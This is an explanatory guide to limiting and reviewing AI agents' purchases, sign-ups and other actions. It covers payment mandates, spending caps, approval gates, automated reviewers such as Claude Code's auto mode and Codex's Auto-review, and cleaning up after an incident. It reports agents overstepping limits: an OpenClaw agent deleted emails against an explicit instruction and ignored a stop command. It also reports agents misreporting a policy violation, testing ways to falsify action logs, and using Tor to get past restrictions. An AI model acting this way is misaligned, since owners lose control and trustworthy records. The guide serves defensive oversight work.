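AP2's *Payment Mandate* page defines the spending conditions. An "amount range" limits each payment, and a "budget" caps the running total for a mandate that the agent may use repeatedly. A recurrence condition sets how often and how many times the agent may use that mandate. There is no separate daily budget, but an owner could get much the same effect by setting, for example, a $60 budget on a mandate that expires after a day.

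The protocol offers weak protection against a looping agent when a mandate is meant for a single purchase. The specification forbids an agent to reuse an open mandate unless it has received a signed rejection of the previous attempt, but this rule applies to the agent's own software, which may be faulty. The credential provider may refuse a second use, but the documentation doesn't require it to. The provider must check every condition written into the mandate, so an owner who wants one domain should include a budget and a maximum of one use, and ask the provider whether it actually counts uses.

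Tracking an agent's total spending is harder when several companies are involved. If a mandate allows payment from two cards issued by different banks, each bank may know only about its own payments. EMVCo, which manages the EMV card specifications, released a draft framework for comment in 2026. It says that cumulative budgets and recurring purchases may require a persistent record shared among the participants, and it proposes services to hold that record. Because the framework is a draft, an owner can't yet assume that a total limit will apply across providers.

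A limit can also be wrong because of confusion over units. AP2 defines the amount range in cents, so the 20000 in the trainers example means $200. But the page that defines the range also gives an example with a maximum of 100.50, which isn't a whole number of cents, and an example budget of 1000.00, with no mention of cents. Software that read 20000 as dollars would turn a $200 limit into a $20,000 one. A trial purchase just above the intended limit would reveal the mistake if it went through.

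### Coinbase's x402 and the OpenAI–Stripe checkout

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, designed the x402 payment protocol for agents that pay for things such as data or web pages. In the exchange described by You et al., the agent requests a page, and the server replies with the price, the address to pay and a deadline. The agent's wallet signs a transfer, usually of a stablecoin, and a company called a facilitator submits it to the blockchain. The token contract, the program that keeps the stablecoin's balances, checks the signature and moves the money.

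In the main version of x402, each signature works only once and fixes the payer, the payee, the exact amount and the period in which the transfer is valid, so nobody who intercepts it can redirect the money or increase the sum. But the signature proves only that somebody with the wallet's key approved the transfer, and an unattended agent's software has that key. In the looping example, the agent could sign 200 valid transfers of $12, each within its own limit, and the token contract would accept them until the wallet was empty.

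The signature doesn't identify the order either. Suppose a registrar accepts x402 and sells acmecorp.dev and acmecorp.app for $12 each. When a payment arrives, the blockchain shows the amount and the payee but not which domain it was for, so the registrar has to match the payment to the order in its own records. In tests on local copies of real contract code, You et al. got a payment for one order accepted for a different order at the same price in all 300 trials. When they replaced a random number in the signed message with a code computed from the order's terms, the attack failed every time.

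The signature also does not usually restrict who can submit the payment. Anyone holding the signature could have submitted 98.7% of the 26,653 authorisations that You and colleagues sampled on Base, Coinbase's blockchain network. This matters more for theft and disputes than for overspending, because the money would still have gone to the named payee.

AP2 can use x402 to make its payments, but the token contract checks only what the wallet signed, not whether the payment is within the mandate's budget. You et al. call this difference the "authority gap". If the credential provider or the wallet's software doesn't enforce the budget before signing, the blockchain won't do so afterwards.

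OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) gives the merchant a restricted card credential. The issuer checks the merchant, the amount and the expiry date, as it would for a virtual card. It suits an owner who wants the agent to buy from one known shop, because a company that already handles card payments enforces the cap. But a limit on each credential doesn't restrict how many credentials the agent can obtain, so the owner needs to ask whether the issuer also limits the total.

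| Protocol | What it proves | What it caps | What it leaves to the merchant |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2, owner absent | The owner, or a trusted agent provider, approved the conditions | Each payment or the total, if the mandate includes those limits | Checking the goods against the checkout mandate |
| x402, main version | Somebody with the wallet's key approved this transfer | One exact amount, to one payee, before a deadline | Matching the payment to the right order |
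| ACP | An issuer provided a credential for this merchant | The amount, within the credential's lifetime | Checking that the goods match the order |

None of the three can confirm that the owner will be happy with the purchase. AP2 comes closest because it can list the acceptable goods, but this requires more from the owner and the merchant. For a single domain from a known registrar, a virtual card with a low total limit is probably enough.

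### Hard caps and alerts

Unlike a hard cap, which blocks a payment, an alert only reports it and leaves somebody else to act, as Fowler's card app did.

Cloud computing makes the difference expensive, because the customer runs up charges first and receives the bill later. A cloud "budget" sounds like a cap, but it often only sends a message while the servers keep running. Billing data can also lag behind actual use. The total bill when somebody finally stops the agent is roughly

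total = A + r × (d + t)

where A is the amount that triggers the alert, r is the spending per hour, d is the delay in the billing data and t is the time it takes a person to respond. The agent that tried to index DN42 spent an average of about $272 an hour. With an alert at $100, an assumed data delay of 12 hours and a response within one hour, the bill would be about $3,636. Lowering the alert to $10 would save only $90. Almost all of the bill comes from the delay.

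Before giving an agent a cloud key, the owner should check the provider's documentation for how old the billing data can be and what happens to running servers and new requests when the budget runs out. Some owners connect a budget to a program that shuts the servers down without waiting for a person, but the program still acts on late data. In the same example, automatic shutdown would reduce the bill only to about $3,364.

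A limit on resources takes effect sooner than one that depends on the bill. If an agent can run at most two servers, the provider immediately refuses its request for a third. If each server costs $0.50 an hour (an invented price) and the agent's key expires after 24 hours, the servers can cost at most $24, provided something shuts them down when the key expires. Charges for outgoing traffic or storage need their own limits, since two small servers can still send a lot of data.

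Alerts are useful alongside caps. In the looping example, an alert after the first domain purchase would let the owner know that something was wrong before the daily limit reset. Owners should also check whether a cap applies to each provider separately or to all of them together. Stripe's default limit of $100 a month with any one provider would stop the loop after eight domains, at $96, but an agent that used ten providers could spend up to $1,000 a month.

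### Accounts that cost nothing

A spending limit doesn't stop an agent from opening free accounts, because they cost nothing. An agent with a $20 budget could open a thousand free accounts, like the one on PyPI, without spending any of it. Free sign-ups also don't need a payment mandate, because there is no payment to authorise.

Free trials can be worse, because some turn into paid subscriptions. The agent signs up for $0, and the first charge arrives a month later, after the task has ended and any daily limit has reset many times. If the subscription costs $15 a month, a $20 limit on each payment won't block any of the charges.

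If a free trial requires a card, a card locked to another merchant should make the sign-up fail. A single-use card may pass the sign-up and then fail at the first real charge, but a failed charge doesn't necessarily end the contract. Preventing the sign-up requires a ban on new accounts rather than a spending limit. The harness should count each trial as a purchase at its full later price, so that an agent can't treat a $180-a-year subscription as free.

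### Checking the limit when the deal closes

Even a correct spending limit can fail if the agent relies on an old copy of it. Reid and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a company that authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware in an online marketplace. Maintenance problems stretch the agent's negotiations with a seller's agent over several days.

During the negotiation, the person responsible realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access management system. But the agent checked its authority only once, at the start, so it closes the deal at a price above the new limit. The seller's agent cannot know about the correction, and the company's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

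Software engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. The longer the gap, the more likely something has changed. A check at the start of a negotiation is still useful because it stops the agent from wasting days on hardware the company can't afford, but the binding check has to come immediately before the agent commits the company. A contract can commit the company well before it pays, so a cap on the card would take effect too late.

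Reid and colleagues suggest that the agent ask for confirmation before it commits to the final deal. A more reliable control would be for the harness to hold the acceptance message, read the current limit from the access system and block the message if the price is too high. As with the count of registered domains, the harness must add the price to the total before it sends the acceptance. Otherwise, two simultaneous $6,000 deals could each pass a $10,000 limit.

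Signed mandates have the same problem. A mandate for $20,000 still authorises $20,000 after the owner changes the figure elsewhere, unless the credential provider also checks the current limit. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task. If the company's mandate had expired after an hour, like the one in the trainers example, the agent would have needed a new one to close the deal days later, and the company could have signed the new one for $10,000. On a blockchain, cancelling a signed transfer works only if the cancellation takes effect before the payment does.

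The marketplace can add a cooling-off period, which Reid and colleagues also recommend. This would give the company time to discover the mistake and withdraw, but the seller would have to hold the hardware in the meantime and may charge for that or refuse. A check at closing requires only a single lookup by the company.

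## Which actions need approval, and who should give it

A spending limit doesn't block unwanted purchases that fall within it, so the owner also needs to require approval for some actions. But requiring approval for every action soon stops working, because people who see too many requests stop reading them. The owner has to decide in advance which actions are worth an interruption.

### Sorting actions into allowed, held and refused

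Four questions sort the actions that the list of permissions covers:

- **Cost.** How much will the owner pay in total, including renewals and later charges?
- **Reversibility.** Can the owner undo the action alone, completely and for free?
- **Outsiders.** Does the action affect anyone who has not agreed to it?
- **Permanence.** Will something still exist when the task ends, such as an account, a name or a contract?

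The harness can allow an action without approval if it costs nothing, or less than a small amount the owner has set, as long as the owner can undo it, outsiders lose nothing and nothing remains afterwards. It should hold other actions for approval, but refuse outright any that take something from an outsider or commit the owner to payments with no fixed end. An owner who wants to do one of these can do it themselves.

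It is easy to misjudge whether an action can be undone. Scott's *Claude agent hacked a gym's booking API* reports that the agent in the Melbourne gym case could cancel a stranger's booking, but the gym's system correctly rejected its attempt to restore another member's record. An agent's owner should treat an action as irreversible if only somebody else can undo it.

The table applies the rule to four actions. The subscription and its price are invented.

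| Action | Total cost | Can the owner undo it? | Effect on outsiders | What remains | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | None, or a fraction of a cent | Nothing to undo | A search company receives the query | Nothing the owner must manage | Allow |
| Free sign-up | None today | Partly, since the company may keep some data | A company gets contact details and a new customer | An account and probably a contract | Hold if the scope names the service; otherwise refuse |
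| One-year order for acmecorp.dev | $10.11 | No | Nobody else can register the name | A domain in the owner's name | Hold |
| Yearly subscription with automatic renewal | $180 a year until cancelled | Perhaps, within a refund period | The seller may keep charging | A contract with no fixed end | Refuse |

The web search has an exception when the query contains a customer's name and medical details, because the agent is then disclosing them to an outside company and the owner can't take them back.

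The harness blocks the subscription because it renews. If renewal were turned off and the total fixed at $180, the harness could hold the order for approval instead. But the owner would still have to read the terms, which is most of the work of subscribing, so it would take little extra effort for the owner to sign up and leave the agent only to compare the plans.

### What an approval request must show

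OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people connect to their email, calendars and other services, and ClawHub is a site that offers add-on skills for it. One of these skills has instructions for registering domains and paying for them in USDC, a stablecoin, from a wallet file on the owner's computer. The skill's sample code places the order with a single line, under the comment "payment handled automatically".

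ClawHub's *Domain Name Registration For Agents* (2026) includes a scan, dated 10 May, that gave the skill a warning and found no step requiring the user to approve the price, domain, number of years, wallet or payment network. The scanner reads a skill's files without running them, so the finding shows that the skill lacks this safeguard, but not that any agent has used it to buy an unwanted domain.

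ClawHub recommends that every paid registration require a confirmation showing the domain, the term, the total cost, the network, the wallet address and whether the action is reversible. The confirmation should also show the renewal terms and the registrant's name. The name matters because an agent that copied the skill's own example would register the owner's domain to a fictional person. The example creates a profile for "Agent Smith" of 123 AI Street, with an email address at the skill provider's domain, and the provider reuses the profile for later orders.

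For the order in the table, a complete request could look like this:

| Field | What the owner sees |
|---|---|
| Exact item | acmecorp.dev, one domain, no extras |
| Term | One year |
| Total price | $10.11, charged to the company card |
| Renewal | Off; the domain lapses unless someone renews it |
| In whose name | Acme Corp, with its office address and the owner's email |
| Can it be undone? | No refund; the owner can let the domain lapse |

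The harness should copy these details from the order and the seller's reply. If the model writes the request, it may get them wrong, as Operator did with the price of the eggs. The total must also include the seller's fees. The provider behind the ClawHub skill adds a 20% markup, so a $30 domain comes to $36.

An approval should cover only the order on the screen, because a general "yes, buy the domains" gives the agent far more discretion than most owners intend. If the price or the name changes, the harness should ask again and cancel the order if nobody answers. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similarly narrow approval for actions that its automated reviewer has refused. According to *Auto-review*, a page of the Codex documentation, the user's approval covers only the exact action and one retry, not similar actions later.

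In an earlier scan of the same skill, ClawHub advised owners to require manual signing, for example with a hardware wallet, a separate device that keeps the key and signs a payment only when a person confirms it. This is a stronger response to ClawHub's warning than adding a sentence to the skill that tells the agent to ask before paying, because an agent that did not ask would be unable to pay.

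### Why an instruction to ask first is not a gate

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, lost control of an OpenClaw agent that she had told to wait for her approval. She had used it for weeks to tidy a small test inbox. She then had it work on her real inbox, asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to".

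When the agent began deleting emails, Yue used her phone to tell it to stop, but it continued until she ran to the computer and shut down its processes. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* describes screenshots in which the agent admitted that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails without showing her a plan. The researcher Kate Crawford later overstated the loss at Mobile World Congress, where she spoke of an entire deleted inbox, as Ahmed (2026) recounts in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*.

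Yue blamed compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session reaches that limit, the harness replaces older text with a summary. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and she believed the summary had dropped her instruction, but she wasn't sure this was the whole explanation. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, and thought she might have missed one.

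When Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her rule, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." She had just restated the rule in her question, so the reply doesn't show whether the rule was in the agent's context when it deleted the emails, even though it seems to contradict her explanation.

According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent then saved the rule in a memory file, which survives compaction. This makes the agent less likely to forget the rule, but the agent can still misread or ignore it. The university lab's agent and Operator had also acted despite an instruction to wait or confirm. In all three cases, the software would run the action whether or not anyone had approved it.

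Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code also distinguishes instructions from the permission rules that the harness enforces. Claude Code's automated checker will block an action if the user has said "don't push" in the conversation, but it rereads the conversation for every check, so it can also lose that instruction when the conversation is compacted. To guarantee that an action is blocked, Anthropic tells users to add a rule that denies it.

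To test whether purchases require approval, an owner can remove the agent's instruction to ask for it, request a cheap purchase and leave any approval request unanswered. If the order goes through, the system has no control that blocks purchases until someone approves them.

### How well people review an agent's actions

Even when an agent cannot act without approval, the protection depends on the reviewer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the most detailed comparison of human and automated reviewers. In auto mode, a classifier rather than the user checks the agent's actions.

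Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. The testers thought they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier.

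| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The people caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. About 10% got past both, compared with the 9.5% expected if their errors had been independent. Their errors overlapped more than that small difference suggests, since people blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed. A person who reviewed whatever the classifier let through would therefore have stopped only 6 of the 1,053 commands.

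The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is approval fatigue, in which people who receive many requests begin to accept them out of habit. The classifier's rate didn't change with session length.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of these prompts are probably harmless, and a careful reviewer would approve those too, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. They may dislike a plan rather than think it dangerous, but they would have to read it before rejecting it for either reason.

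Frequent prompts also encourage people to remove the approval step. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission prompts. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff using Codex had pre-approved every command beginning with "python". Such a rule permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or place an order.

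The 13.6% figure may not apply elsewhere. The testers had no files, money or reputation at stake, so they may have been less careful than people working on their own projects. They also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful. Anthropic didn't test purchases, and people might do considerably better with them, because a request to pay $10.11 for a domain is much easier to read than a shell command.

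Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells Claude Code, announced the new default in the same article as the study, and promoted auto mode by claiming that business customers who use it submit about 25% more code changes. This doesn't make the figures wrong, and Anthropic published enough detail to reconstruct the table above. In a blog post about the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant approvals. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous actions would still get through, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection.

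Anthropic's evidence from real sessions points in the same direction but is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. Users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm.

### How well automated reviewers do

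A checker's catch rate means little without its false-alarm rate, because a checker that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. Anthropic gave no false-alarm rate for the study with paid testers. The best available figure is in Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes an earlier version. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the system wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions.

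That version worked in two stages. A fast first stage answered only yes or no and leaned towards blocking, which produced false alarms on 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second stage reasoned about the actions that the first had flagged. It reduced false alarms to 0.4% but also let through more of the dangerous actions.

Anthropic tested the same system on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the system missed nine (17%). These cases resemble unauthorised acquisitions more closely than the planted commands do, because the agent was trying to help and went too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected some of the cases because an employee had refused the action, so these cases can't be used to tell whether the classifier is better than a careful person.

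In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history, and approving one action does not approve the next. The same mistake could easily happen with purchases. "Get the site online" might be taken as consent to buy a domain, and approval of the .dev name as approval of the .com.

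Trębacz and colleagues describe OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review. Codex normally works in a sandbox with restricted file access and no network, and asks for approval when it needs to go beyond those limits. With Auto-review on, those requests go to a separate agent. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 needed approval. The reviewer accepted 713 and refused seven. After the refusals, Codex found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

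Without the automated reviewer, somebody would have had to answer 720 requests. A person can read three requests properly but not 720, which is probably the best argument for automated review. However, nobody sees 713 of the requests. If one of those were a domain order, the owner might first see it on the card statement.

Trębacz and colleagues also report that Auto-review refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent was overeager. It approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved, which suggests few false alarms. But that test treats the users' decisions as correct, and some users probably approved requests out of habit.

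Anthropic's and OpenAI's reviewers receive different information. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and most tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its calls. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and found that the classifier performed worse when they were included. Because the results are also missing, the classifier can't check the price a registrar returned unless the order repeats it or the owner configures the harness to pass it on. OpenAI's reviewer receives tool results and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning. It can therefore compare an order with the quoted price, but it is also more vulnerable to misleading explanations.

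Neither company's figures cover purchases or sign-ups that an agent made on its own initiative. Anthropic's list of actions that auto mode blocks by default includes changes to DNS records but doesn't name domain orders, payments or new accounts. Auto mode's classifier also blocks actions that go beyond the user's request, so it may well stop some of these. OpenAI's summary of what Auto-review blocks covers leaked data, searches for credentials, weakened security and destructive actions. A checker's good record on destructive commands doesn't show that it will also catch the purchase of an unwanted $12 domain.

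### Matching the reviewer to the action

A checker can judge whether the owner has already agreed to something, but it can't agree on the owner's behalf. If the request didn't specify a domain name, even a careful checker can't determine which one the owner would have picked. This is the main reason to have a person approve orders, contracts and anything else in the owner's name.

Human approval also makes it clearer who is responsible. Ahmed reports that Crawford uses the term "accountability laundering" for companies that blame an algorithm when something goes wrong, and that she wants audits that trace an agent's actions from start to finish. When a named person approves an order, the record shows who accepted it. If an automated checker approves it, the owner still has to pay, although nobody decided to buy that item. The person who set the checker's rules should then answer for the result.

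This argument fails if the person doesn't read the request. Human approval suits actions that are rare, easy to describe and dependent on what the owner wants. Automated review suits frequent technical actions, such as shell commands and web requests, where people tire quickly and the danger is often visible in the command itself. For the four actions in the first table, that means:

- a web search needs no approval, although a checker can look for private data in the query
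- a listed free sign-up goes to the person whose name and email address it uses
- a domain order goes to whoever controls the budget and will be responsible for the domain
- the owner takes out a yearly subscription personally

An order that fails the harness's own checks on price or name should never reach a person.

Reserving human approval for rare actions may not be enough. Even early in a session, before much fatigue could have set in, Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands the company had inserted. Clear requests should help, as should asking the owner to choose between two names or type the amount instead of pressing "approve". An owner could likewise check whether reviewers are paying attention by occasionally inserting a fake order for the wrong domain.

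Both companies advise against relying on automated review alone. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. OpenAI describes Auto-review as a complement to good sandboxing and monitoring. It warns that Auto-review can make mistakes and evaluates an action only when the agent asks permission to cross a boundary. Willison would go further and run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

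### Defaults in Claude Code and Codex

Most people keep a product's default settings, so the default often determines who reviews an action. The two main coding agents now have different defaults. The table is based on the companies' documentation, which for Codex dates from May 2026.

| Product and setting | Who reviews by default | What happens without an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, interactive session, version 2.1.283 or later | The classifier | After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total, it returns to asking the user |
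| Claude Code, unattended run, version 2.1.302 or later | Nobody, unless the owner sets up a reviewer | It denies any call that needs approval and has none |
| Codex, interactive session | The user, when the agent needs to leave its sandbox | The action waits |
| Codex with Auto-review, which the user must turn on | A reviewer agent | It ends the turn after 3 refusals in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

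Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans in August 2026 and later for every plan, although organisations that use its configuration for US health privacy law still start with manual approval. On 22 October it announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps the following week. OpenAI kept the user as the default reviewer in Codex, but its own staff use Auto-review for most of their work in the desktop app.

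Neither default is designed around purchases. Auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions. This is convenient for coding but risky when a request for "a good .dev domain" leaves the name and price open. In Codex, a request to open a new website triggers a review, but once the user or the reviewer has allowed the site, the agent may be able to place an order there without another review. OpenAI's internal setup has a similar gap, because it permits expected destinations and requires approval only for unfamiliar domains. A registrar the company already uses would presumably count as expected.

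An owner can close much of this gap in Claude Code with an "ask" rule for the registrar's purchase tool, which makes Claude Code prompt the user even in auto mode. The tool's developer can also mark it as requiring user interaction, which prevents the classifier from approving the call. Both controls work best on a dedicated purchase tool. A rule for shell commands matches the text of the command, and Anthropic warns that when Claude runs commands from inside its own code, it can write them in forms the rule doesn't match.

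## Finding, stopping and undoing an acquisition

Some unauthorised purchases and sign-ups will get past approval gates, and the owner may learn of one from an unfamiliar charge or a welcome email. Stopping the agent is usually quick, but dealing with what it obtained takes longer because an account, domain or server is on somebody else's systems and remains there after the agent stops.

### What to do, in order

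1. **Stop the agent from outside the conversation.** End its process, along with any scheduled tasks and helper agents it started. A typed "stop" worked in the university lab, but Summer Yue's agent ignored hers.
2. **Revoke its credentials.** These include tokens, cards, login sessions and wallet allowances. Test a revoked token to confirm that it fails, and look for keys the agent created for itself, because cancelling the original token may leave them working.
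3. **Copy the records before cleaning up.** Save the logs, emails and receipts, the agent's instructions, and the contents of its container.
4. **List everything it obtained**, including free accounts and anything with a later charge.
5. **Take control of each item**, then decide whether to keep or close it.
6. **Ask for refunds.** Check the deadlines on the first day, because some last only five days.
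7. **Tell the people affected.**

Copying the records comes early because a container may delete its files when it shuts down, and the log may hold the only password to an account the agent opened. But an owner losing $272 an hour should stop the agent first, even at the risk of losing some evidence.

The agent's own account can't replace the records. In the "continue" incident, Cuadros and Maiga found that the main agent first reported a technical failure, blaming a missing dependency. In a later structured debrief, it called the episode a policy violation. An owner who had read only the first report might have helped the agent finish the installation.

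The lab's first clean-up was incomplete because the reviewing agent checked the list of machine-wide packages, which didn't include the 107 directories or the damaged registry. A comparison of the registry file before and after the incident clearly showed that 107 new entries had replaced the original 17. An owner can make the same comparison by saving a copy of the agent's workspace and a list of its accounts before each task.

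The record should also explain why each action happened. In *Agentic AI and DNS liability with Alan Woods (CleanDNS)* (Catania, 2026), Woods, a lawyer at a company that handles domain abuse, argues that timestamps and usernames are not enough to defend an automated decision. A business must also show how a particular report led to a particular action. He mainly discusses companies that suspend domains, and his company sells that service, but the advice applies equally to an owner who later disputes a purchase.

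### What remains after the agent stops

Suppose an agent has started two servers that each cost $0.50 an hour. If the owner stops the agent but forgets to shut down the servers, they will cost another $720 over the next 30 days.

Free accounts can also cause problems. In AISI's hacking exercise, later agents reused GitHub accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. Ending the earlier agent's run would not have closed those accounts. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left on the site and to notify the users the agents had contacted.

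An agent may also have opened an account with an invented name and a disposable email address. The owner then can't receive a password reset, and the account details don't link it to the owner. Unless the password is in the agent's log, the owner has to ask the provider to close an account they can't prove is theirs. The time of the sign-up and the network address it came from may help support the request.

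The owner should take over the agent's inbox first and close it last, because whoever controls it can reset the passwords of every account that uses it. If the agent opened accounts with an address at a domain it registered, and the owner lets that domain lapse, the next registrant can receive mail sent to that address and use it to reset those accounts' passwords.

Before deleting a domain, the owner should check whether a working site depends on it. Woods warns that taking down a domain can lose a business its customers, even when the people doing it see it as a low-risk technical step.

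### Records that reveal an acquisition

The harness's tool-call log is the best place to start, because it may contain the order, with the time and the domain name. It records much less about a script that the agent ran from the shell, and an agent may be able to falsify it. According to Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, about 7% of the OpenAI agents examined after the Hugging Face attack had run small tests of a way to make the record show a different command from the one they ran. Lu and Bengio recommend a separate monitor that receives copies of the agent's actions through a one-way channel, so that the agent can't alter the stored copies.

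The owner can easily find sign-up and receipt emails by searching their mailbox for words such as "verify", "welcome" and "invoice". The search will miss any account opened with an address the owner doesn't control, such as the PyPI account. An agent with access to the mailbox can also delete the messages.

A card authorisation, the issuer's record of approving a charge, usually appears within minutes. It shows the merchant and the amount but rarely the item. Most free accounts leave no such record, and neither do payments from a cryptocurrency wallet. A cloud provider may not charge the card until the end of the month.

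A network log can show the first time the agent's machine contacts a new destination. Traffic through Tor triggered AISI's alert. The agent was using Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. Ordinary traffic to GitHub would probably not have stood out, because programmers' tools contact the site constantly. If an agent runs on a vendor's servers, the company's network log also doesn't record most of what the agent does.

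Public certificate logs list most of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. An owner can set an alert for new certificates containing the company's name, which would catch acmecorp.app soon after the agent put a secure site on it. The alert would miss domains with unrelated names, and it might miss domains with no site because they may never get a certificate.

Public registration records give a domain's registrar and creation date, but the owner must already know the domain name to look it up, and registrars now hide most personal contact details. The list of domains in the owner's registrar account is more useful, though it leaves out any the agent bought elsewhere.

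An owner can test these records before anything goes wrong. ITWeb suggests asking which agents can initiate a payment and on whose authority, and which agents hold credentials that will still work after the person who created them leaves. A company that needs a week to answer will also be slow to investigate a purchase.

### How long detection took

| Event | Time before somebody noticed | Who noticed |
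|---|---|---|
| Operator buys eggs | A few minutes | Fowler, from a card alert |
| The lab's agent installs software | About 12 minutes after the exchange began | The head of the lab, who saw the agent behaving oddly |
| The lab's machine-wide package | About 18 hours | The reviewing agent, in a routine check |
| The lab's 107 directories and damaged registry | About three days | Investigators, in a forensic review |
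| Malicious package on PyPI | About an hour before removal | PyPI's security systems |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | Up to about three months, from April to 24 July | Anthropic, in a review of old logs |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | About seven months, from January to August | Anthropic, while collecting logs for outside investigators |
| AISI's hacking exercise | Up to three days, from 25 to 28 July | AISI's security team, from a network alert |

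The table includes only events that somebody eventually noticed, so it probably makes detection look quicker than it is.

PyPI was quick partly because it looks for malicious code. Reports from trusted users carry extra weight and can trigger an automatic quarantine (PyPI, 2026). Even so, when attackers tampered with the popular package LiteLLM, the first report came after 1 hour 19 minutes, and PyPI took another 1 hour 12 minutes to quarantine it. If an agent claimed a package name and published harmless code under it, these systems would be unlikely to react.

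The removal of the package didn't alert Anthropic, which found the incident only when it reviewed its logs. According to its July report, it notified the three affected organisations on 27 July, three days after identifying the incidents. The two it reached had not noticed anything.

A search of old logs can also miss incidents. Anthropic missed its fourth incident in a search that relied on an agent. In its wider search, it first ran a simple scan of about 481 million logs for signs such as public web addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that remained. An owner with far fewer logs could search for the addresses of registrars and payment companies, then read the matches.

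AISI's testing team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert, and AISI ended all the runs within an hour. But the timeline reproduced by Willison (2026) shows that a GitHub user had publicly warned of malware during the run, probably before AISI knew of the problem. The user had no obvious way to tell that the account belonged to a government test.

Somebody has to be responsible for following up each alert, even if most turn out to be harmless. Lu and Bengio report that in late May an OpenAI team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without authorisation, but nobody recognised the wider risk. The broader investigation began on 19 July, after security monitoring raised an alert.

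### Deleting a domain and getting the money back

Shutting down an acquisition doesn't necessarily undo the harm. PyPI's removal of the malicious package prevented new downloads, but the code had already run on 15 systems, and the credentials it took would have kept working until their owner changed them. Deleting a cloud server stops future charges but doesn't cancel the existing bill.

The add grace period for a new domain lasts five days from registration for most generic endings, including .com. If the registrar deletes the domain within that time, the registry credits the registrar with the registration fee, but ICANN doesn't require the registrar to pass the credit on to the customer. GoDaddy gives customers five days to ask for a refund on most new registrations. Cloudflare treats successful registrations as non-refundable, so its customers get no money back even if they delete the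 domain within the five days.

ICANN also limits the credits, because speculators once registered huge numbers of domains, tested how much traffic each attracted, and returned most of them within the five days. Each month, a registrar can receive credits for deleting up to 10% of its net new registrations or 50 domains, whichever is greater, unless the registry grants an exemption.

This matters for the faulty agent in the earlier example that ordered 200 domains for $2,400. Suppose its registrar sold 1,000 other domains that month and deleted none of them. If it deletes all 200 of the agent's domains, its net new registrations are 1,000, so it can receive credits for 100 deletions. It would have to bear the registry's fees for the other 100 or refuse to refund the customer for them, and a small registrar may refuse.

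A domain deleted during the add grace period becomes available to anyone immediately. A domain deleted later normally enters a 30-day redemption period, during which the owner can recover it for an extra fee. An owner who can't get a refund usually has no reason to delete the domain. It is safer to turn off automatic renewal, close any accounts that use the domain's email addresses, and stop pointing the domain at any server before it expires. Country-code domains have their own deletion rules.

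### Who pays under US law

An owner who doesn't want to pay may have to deal with both the seller and the bank. Even if the bank returns the money, the seller may still be able to claim the price under the contract.

Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999. It defines an electronic agent to include a program that acts "without review or action by an individual", which fits an AI agent well. Under section 14, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. The official comment includes acts by the person's electronic agent, which it treats as a tool. The federal E-SIGN Act also protects contracts made by electronic agents if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person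 to be bound.

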